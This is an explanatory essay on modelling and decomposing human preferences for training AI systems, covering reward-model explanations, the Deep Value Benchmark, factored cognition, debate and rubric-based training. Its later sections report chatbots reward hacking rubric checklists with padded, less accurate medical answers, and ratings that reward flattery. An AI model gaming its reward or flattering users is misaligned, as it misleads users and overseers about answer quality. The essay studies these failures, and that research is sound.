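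Some results would have been hard to guess. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request reduced an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. In a dataset from Anthropic, going along with violent or illegal requests reduced the chance by 14 points. A company that mixed the two datasets could be training its chatbot on conflicting preferences about refusals.

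The readable features were less accurate than a reward model that could use anything in the text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.672 on average, against 0.766 for the reward model. That is about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The full embeddings also did worse than the reward model, so reducing each pair to a few features doesn't explain the whole gap.

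Movva and colleagues checked the features against explanations that some raters in one dataset had written for their preferences. They used a language model to judge the matches, and 60% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one feature active in that pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. The method had never used these explanations, so the overlap is encouraging. But it shows only that the features match the reasons people give, and people sometimes give equally fluent reasons for answers they didn't choose.

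An analysis of the votes can also find a feature only if the answers differ in it. If every answer in a dataset is equally polite, for example, the votes can't show whether the raters value politeness. The PRISM answers came from 21 models and often differed in tone or in whether they engaged with the question. Another dataset used one model instructed to express diverse values, so its answers differed more in subject matter.

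### Testing an explanation by editing the answer

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of reward models' scores by editing the answers. Given two answers that a reward model had scored differently, a language model suggested what the higher-scoring one did right, such as breaking a process into steps. A second language model added that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation was right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall.

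For one reward model, 36% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests. The researchers then trained smaller models to prefer explanations that had passed, and the best of these reached 48%. Some of its failures may have come from clumsy editing.

The method also revealed biases that a developer would want to remove. Some reward models favoured answers that repeated themselves, restated the user's details or used grander wording, such as "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". To counter these biases, He and colleagues added the same features to the worse answers in a set of comparisons and retrained the reward models to prefer the better answers. One model's score on a test of such weaknesses rose from 70% to 78%, compared with 75% after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

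These experiments explain the reward model's scores but not the raters' judgements. A reward model may give padded answers higher scores because raters liked padding, or because the padded answers in its training data happened to be better. Showing the edited answers to raters would help to separate these explanations. But people get tired and remember earlier versions, so researchers couldn't repeat the test as freely as they can with software.

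### Modelling the judgement whole

Accuracy is one reason not to break a judgement into components. Compressing chatbot answers into a few readable features lost about a third of what a reward model had learned. In the Reddit study, adding attributes improved predictions slightly, but that model could still use everything else in the comment.

A list of components can also impose categories that don't fit. The 19 attributes for Reddit comments did not include whether a comment was correct, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Among the text measures for PRISM, the measure labelled "factual" hardly tracked what people meant by the word. A developer who trusted that label could reward answers for containing more numbers and believe that the chatbot was becoming more factual. A model without labels could also learn to favour answers with more numbers, but its developer would have no label suggesting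 that this made them more factual.

One reply from supporters of components is that a model with the right components should carry over better to new situations, such as flats where floor area is a poor guide to roominess. There is little evidence for this so far. When Li and colleagues tested their model on Reddit posts from after the training period, its accuracy fell by 15.6 percentage points, compared with 15.7 for the version without attributes.

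The other reply, which has better evidence, is that people can correct a component once they can see it. In the experiments on dilemmas and films, participants' corrections improved predictions in three of the four groups. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena's users tended to vote against refusals even when the alternative was harmful. Because this feature had a name, they could relabel the harmful examples, and a model trained on the relabelled data improved by 37% on a safety test with no loss of general ability.

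Developers can use both an undivided model to make predictions and a readable one to look for influences they want to remove. Agrawal and colleagues similarly used a neural network to find what their simple model of the Moral Machine had missed. Some developers divide the judgement earlier, by having graders work through a checklist.

### Deep values and surface preferences

Suppose someone keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, and these doctors all happen to work in family medicine. An assistant that learned the deeper value would recommend any doctor who explains the options well, while one that learned the surface pattern would keep recommending family doctors, even when the person needed a specialist. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Deep Value Benchmark* to introduce a test of how language models generalise from people's choices.

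In the test, a language model reads about a user's past choices between AI tools. The user might always choose a tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. The model then has to predict which tool the user would choose if the writing styles were swapped. A user who cares about avoiding harm should choose the informal tool, while one who just likes formal language should choose the formal one.

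Nine language models predicted the choice that matched the deeper value only 30% of the time. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Having the models reason step by step lowered the figure to 25%, and telling them to follow the deeper value raised it only to 33%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

The 30% figure measures what the models assume when the examples fit both explanations equally well, so it isn't a score on a test with right answers. Because the value and the style always occurred together, seeing 40 examples instead of 5 made no difference, as one would expect. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the deeper value isn't always the reasonable prediction, and someone who has chosen formal language 40 times may well like formal language.

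Still, the models' assumption would be risky in an assistant that acts for people, and failing to follow an explicit instruction is harder to excuse. The models identified the options well when the researchers told them which values were involved, so the difficulty seems to be inferring a value from a series of choices. Components could also help an assistant decide what to ask. An assistant that represented "explains things well" and "works in family medicine" separately could notice that it had never seen them apart and ask which one mattered, while an assistant with a single score for each doctor would have no obvious question to ask.

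### Checking an AI's model of a person

A person can correct the AI's answer to such a question only if the answer describes what the AI actually uses. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays, using randomly generated weights given to each option's attributes. The models learned the weights only from examples of choices. When the researchers later asked how much each attribute mattered, the models' reports matched the learned weights reasonably well. Further training made the reports more accurate, even for choices it hadn't covered. So a user might one day be able to ask an assistant what it thinks they care about and get a truthful answer. But the models were reporting weights that governed their own choices, which is different from reporting their picture of a user. Even if an assistant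 described that picture accurately, the picture itself could be wrong.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Even if an AI could correctly recover and report every component, it would still need the right goal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that matching people's preferences is not that goal. It proposes that an AI should instead follow standards suited to its role and agreed on by the people it affects. Similarly, a renter's tastes should determine which flats a letting agent recommends, but not whether the agent may hide damp.

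The experiment with returning PRISM participants gives this objection some support. Training on people's ratings made the chatbots more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend, and participants gave higher ratings for both. After controlling for length, each extra point of flattery on a ten-point scale was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. A perfect model of these ratings would therefore give flattery a positive weight. Nobody could tell from the ratings that the weight ought to be zero, because that judgement depends on what a chatbot is for.

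One reply is that people would have to choose the standards too. They would compare proposals, prefer some to others and give reasons, so the same questions would arise about what moved them and whether they knew what it was. Applying a standard also takes judgement. People may agree that a condolence letter should be kind and still need someone to read two drafts and say which is kinder.

This leaves preferences only as evidence of what suits a particular person, within limits that people have agreed on other grounds. It doesn't restore the idea that a good answer is whatever raters prefer. Components would still help in using preferences this way, because a developer who wants to enforce a rule against flattery first has to find out how much flattery adds to the score.

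## Can a judgement be broken into smaller questions?

To find out how much flattery adds to a rating, a developer has to take apart a judgement that someone has already made. Another approach is to ask several smaller questions instead of the big one, then combine the answers. For the Apgar score, for example, hospital staff give a newborn baby 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour, then add up the points. The total only has to show which babies need help, so it needn't match how an experienced midwife sizes up a baby.

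A procedure for preferences, too, only has to reach verdicts that the person accepts. It doesn't have to copy their thinking, so nobody needs to introspect on how they used to decide. A renter might happily choose flats with a scoresheet after years of choosing by feel. But acceptance is a weak test by itself, because people in the choice blindness experiments accepted photographs they had just rejected.

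### Scoring the parts before the whole

Much of the evidence comes from hiring, where employers can later check how well their recruits did. It concerns two separate changes: an interviewer can score each quality on its own instead of forming one impression, and a formula, rather than a person, can combine the information.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, pooled studies of the second change. Formulas predicted job performance, promotion and students' grades consistently and substantially better than people who combined the information by overall impression. This is a gain in accuracy, like the rise from 0.55 to 0.64 when models replaced judges in the lens model studies.

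The psychologist Daniel Kahneman tried both changes in the Israeli Army in 1956. Interviewers had been giving each recruit one overall rating, which predicted later success poorly. Kahneman had them score six qualities instead, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than intuition after an ordinary interview. Intuition was also useful if interviewers waited until they had given all six scores, and combining it with the average predicted best. Structured interviews like these ranked first among hiring methods in a 2021 review, which lowered the estimated accuracy of many methods by 0.10 to 0.20 on the correlation scale.

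Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony extended the idea to business decisions in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019). If a company is considering buying a rival, for example, its staff write a report with a chapter on each issue. They end each chapter by rating how strongly its evidence favours the deal, leaving aside how much the issue matters. Board members go through the ratings one at a time and keep their overall opinions of the deal to themselves until they have finished. Then they discuss the deal as a whole and vote. In an interview published by the NZ Herald, Kahneman said that an essential purpose of the method was "to delay intuition".

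The method has no fixed weights, partly because criteria may interact. The board first considers any question that could settle the decision on its own. There is little evidence for using the method in business. Members of one venture capital firm believed it had improved several of their investments, but according to the article, measuring the effects will take years.

Some simple statistics show why the delay could matter. If n scores each have a typical error of 1 point, and any two errors have a correlation of r, the typical error of their average is

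√((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

With six scores and independent errors, this comes to 0.41 points. But if a good first impression raises all the scores together, so that r is 0.5, the average is off by 0.76 points. This halo effect removes much of the benefit of asking six questions.

People find it hard to judge the parts of a text separately. In *SurveyLens* (2026), experts compared machine-written surveys of academic research. Their preferences for outline and content matched 69.4% of the time, while their preferences for content and references matched only 55.6% of the time. The researchers suspect that headings influenced the judgements of content, though well-organised surveys may simply have better content.

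Smaller questions aren't always easier to answer consistently. Splitting "Was it a good speech?" into parts makes ratings more consistent only if raters can recognise the parts. AAC&U's *VALUE Research Hub*, run by an American association of colleges, describes a study in which expert and non-expert raters scored speeches. They agreed on the overall score with a reliability of 0.63, compared with 0.75 for vocal expression, 0.41 for persuasion and only 0.23 for word choice.

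None of these studies measured whether the procedure brought judgements closer to a person's own considered view, which is what matters for a preference. Raters who scored accuracy and tone before picking an answer might be less swayed by a first impression. But they might also favour whatever is on the scoresheet, just as the students who wrote down reasons for liking a jam seem to have favoured the qualities they wrote about.

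### Dividing a question among helpers

One person who answers all the small questions can let an overall impression affect every answer. Factored cognition prevents this by giving each question to a different helper, who sees only part of the problem. The idea grew out of work by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wanted a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for one person to judge. In his proposal, iterated amplification, people break a hard question into easier ones, and developers train the AI to match the combined answer.

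Suppose a nurse who works nights is choosing between flat A and flat B. The first helper gets a short description of the nurse, but no listings, and writes three questions. How noisy is each bedroom between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m.? How long is the evening journey to the hospital? How much extra travel would the nurse accept for better sleep?

A second helper takes the question about noise and asks what each bedroom overlooks and when that place is busy. A's bedroom overlooks a school playground, and B's overlooks a bar that opens at five, so B is quieter while the nurse is asleep. A third helper finds that B is 15 minutes further from the hospital. The nurse says good sleep would be worth up to half an hour of travel, so the first helper recommends B.

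Anyone can check these steps, and nobody had to ask how the nurse usually picks flats. But the result depends on how the first helper worded the question about noise. If the question had left out the hours, the second helper might have marked B down for being opposite a bar. Whoever splits the question has to foresee which facts will matter in combination. The last of the three questions was also a smaller preference judgement, and the nurse might have answered differently if the helper had asked about rent instead of minutes.

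Ought (2020), a research group that studied factored cognition, tested it on claims about film reviews by Roger Ebert. One person read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. The same person supported the claim with smaller claims, and each smaller claim with quotations. A second reader added quotations that counted against each step. Judges who hadn't read the review each assessed a single step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

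| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims and quotations, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The procedure was good at rejecting false claims but also rejected most of the true ones. Requiring every step to pass makes rejecting true claims likely. If an argument has four sound steps and each has an independent 80% chance of passing, the whole argument passes only 41% of the time. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Ought chose the pass marks in the table after seeing the results, and other settings brought accuracy as low as 55%. The difference between the last two rows may be due to chance.

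In some of the failures, the relevant evidence was spread across several sentences. Ebert called the characters in one film "rich kids" and "brats", which made a false claim that they were high-school students look plausible. The evidence that they were adults was scattered through the review, and no short quotation was enough to outweigh the misleading ones. Another review described how a character, Ruth, puts up with a racist, a driver belching smoke and a stranger who spoils the plot of her novel. No single sentence reveals much about whether the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. Ought expected larger arguments to work better in such cases, but this experiment didn't test any.

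### Trained intuition

Someone who has read hundreds of reviews can sense that the paragraph about Ruth is favourable, and an experienced lawyer may see that an argument won't persuade a judge before being able to say why. Critics of splitting judgements object that such skill comes from thousands of examples and that no short chain of steps reproduces it. Adding more steps won't help if nobody knows which ones are missing.

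Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell accept part of this objection in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They think people can have correct intuitions about values without being able to state the rules behind them. One reply is to train a model on many verdicts about particular cases, so that it learns the same unstated rules. But this abandons the attempt to split the judgement into smaller questions, whereas Kahneman's method splits it and then leaves the final verdict to intuition.

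Irving and Askell focus on a third option, debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides who was more truthful and useful. The person only has to assess the arguments, not think of them. In their example, an assistant helps someone choose between holidays in Alaska and Bali. One side says that Bali is impossible because the person's passport won't arrive in time. The other replies that an express service takes two weeks. If that settles the choice, the person has judged one small point and left the rest of the comparison to intuition. If both debaters are skilled, their silence on other points is some evidence that none would have changed the result.

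This works only if people are good enough judges. Irving and Askell suggest that debate may improve the verdicts of people above some level of skill and magnify the biases of people below it, and they don't know whether most people are above it. In one of their informal trials, which was about theoretical computer science, a listener with no training in the subject believed the lying debater because the listener had misunderstood the question and the honest debater never realised.

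Irving and Askell argue that only experiments with people can settle this, and that the experiments didn't have to wait for better AI, because people could play the debaters. But to score such an experiment, researchers need to know the right answer, and a preference usually has none. They suggest a partial solution for hiring. People may not know whether a given applicant deserves an interview, but most agree that the answer shouldn't depend on whether the applicant's name sounds white or African American. Researchers could therefore test whether debate makes judges less sensitive to the name.

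*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that is relevant to the objection, though it didn't involve debate. In it, 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged answers to 30 realistic legal tasks. An AI model had written the answers at three intended levels of quality. On some tasks, the lawyers scored each answer against a detailed checklist written by legal experts. On others, they picked the better of two answers.

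When lawyers compared whole answers, they preferred the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored answers with a checklist, they gave that answer the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, and took a median of 4.7 minutes per judgement instead of 1.9. On any one checklist item, answers of different quality got the same mark about three-quarters of the time.

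This result supports the objection less than it first appears to, because the better answers also tended to be longer. When the researchers reversed which answer was longer, they estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Removing that part would lower the 66.9% figure to about 56%, close to the checklist's, although length may have helped the checklist scores too. The advantage of comparing whole answers was also smallest among the most senior lawyers, while one would expect it to be largest for them if checklists mainly failed to capture expertise.

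### Checklists and critiques for AI systems

Developers increasingly use such checklists, which they call rubrics, to train chatbots on tasks where software can't verify the answer. A language model marks each item as met or not, and the chatbot's reward is usually the weighted share of items it met. This is the additive model again, with the components written down in advance.

How well the result matches people's preferences depends heavily on who writes the checklist. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. They asked language models to pick the preferred answer with no checklist, with one the model wrote, and with one written by people who had seen the request but not the answers.

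| Judge | No checklist | Model's checklist | People's checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Conventional reward models scored 47% to 50%. The pairs were deliberately difficult, and in many of them people had rejected the longer or better-formatted answer, so these figures would be higher on ordinary pairs. Even so, the last column is good evidence that a few yes-or-no questions, usually four to six, can reproduce most of people's overall verdicts. Having the models write more checklists barely helped. The models' checklists tended to miss requirements that the request only implied, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

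*SpeechCritic* (2026) reports that people's judgements of five qualities of recorded speech predicted which recording they preferred overall. Weighting the five equally worked at least as well as a more flexible formula, which was right 92.1% of the time. This is consistent with Dawes's findings on equal weights. For English–Spanish recordings, on which raters agreed less, equal weighting was right 82.6% of the time. People supplied both the part scores and the overall verdict, so a halo effect could have raised these percentages.

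*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write checklists that would reproduce experts' choices between long research reports. The checklists predicted 65.7% of the choices, while any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Splitting a judgement into parts can also make a model agree less with people. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), GPT-4o rated how well answers followed instructions. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.54 with people's when it used one overall question, and 0.17 when it scored the parts.

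Some developers have the model write a critique of both answers before choosing, instead of filling in a checklist. Because there are only two options, the model can easily choose correctly for the wrong reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that 20% to 30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique, and more for some models. In one example, a model correctly preferred an account of the French Revolution but praised its structure, while the human critic had chosen it because the other account contained historical errors.

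Wang and colleagues then rewarded models for making the same main points as human critics, as well as for choosing correctly. The models became better at predicting people's choices. This suggests that the reasons people give contain useful information that their choices don't. It doesn't show that the models learned what led the critics to their judgements, because a human critique may be a confabulation.

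### When an answer meets every item

People can reject an answer that passes a checklist. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for code that will translate every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't realistic. The model's checklist required particular programming tools and was written as if the job could be done. One answer passed even though it falsely claimed to handle every case. People preferred an answer that admitted the problem and offered a limited version, but it counted as incomplete under the checklist.

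Even a good checklist can fail to decide between two answers. In another example, two answers about drinking water both met every item on a list that people had written, so the model judging them had to invent another criterion to choose between them.

Training makes such gaps more serious, because a chatbot can learn to exploit them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot on medical checklists and had three leading language models compare its answers with those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained chatbot on 85.8% of requests when they had the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained chatbot's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

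One likely cause is that about 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded answers for including something. A checklist writer can easily list the facts a good answer should mention, but can't list every way an answer might ramble or mislead.

Training a model on the sum of the items can also make its answers worse by other criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a medical chatbot that was trained in this way and then told "My baby has a fever." It replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that doctors had written for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in a long text. Over the whole test, training raised the chatbot's checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctors' criteria that it hadn't trained on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Shortening the answers by 42% made no difference to the second score.

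Under a weighted sum, a chatbot that misses the one urgent decision can make up the points with easy advice about fluids and rest. The researchers therefore grouped related items and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of them. If a checklist has ten equal items, four of them about urgent care, an answer that misses only one of those four scores 0.9 under a sum, but 0.6 if the four count only together. Kahneman's make-or-break questions serve a similar purpose, as did the rules of interviewees in the kidney study who wouldn't trade one feature against another.

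The chatbot scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria when the checklist items were grouped and each group included a clause naming something that would void it. That was a clear improvement on 26.0, but still well below the untrained model's score. Other researchers leave out a random selection of items at each training step, so that the chatbot is never trained on quite the same list twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing the checklist before training starts.

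Language models did the judging in these training experiments, so the results are only indirect evidence of what people would dislike. There is better evidence that checklists can improve answers when they aren't used for training. In a small study in *ProactBench* (2026), eight people compared a model's ordinary answers with answers it wrote while it could see the checklist. They preferred the answers written with the checklist 70% to 85% of the time, depending on how good the ordinary answer had been. The harm from training also varied by subject. When the researchers who tested the medical chatbot trained other chatbots on writing tasks, both of their model judges preferred the trained version almost every time, even without seeing a checklist.
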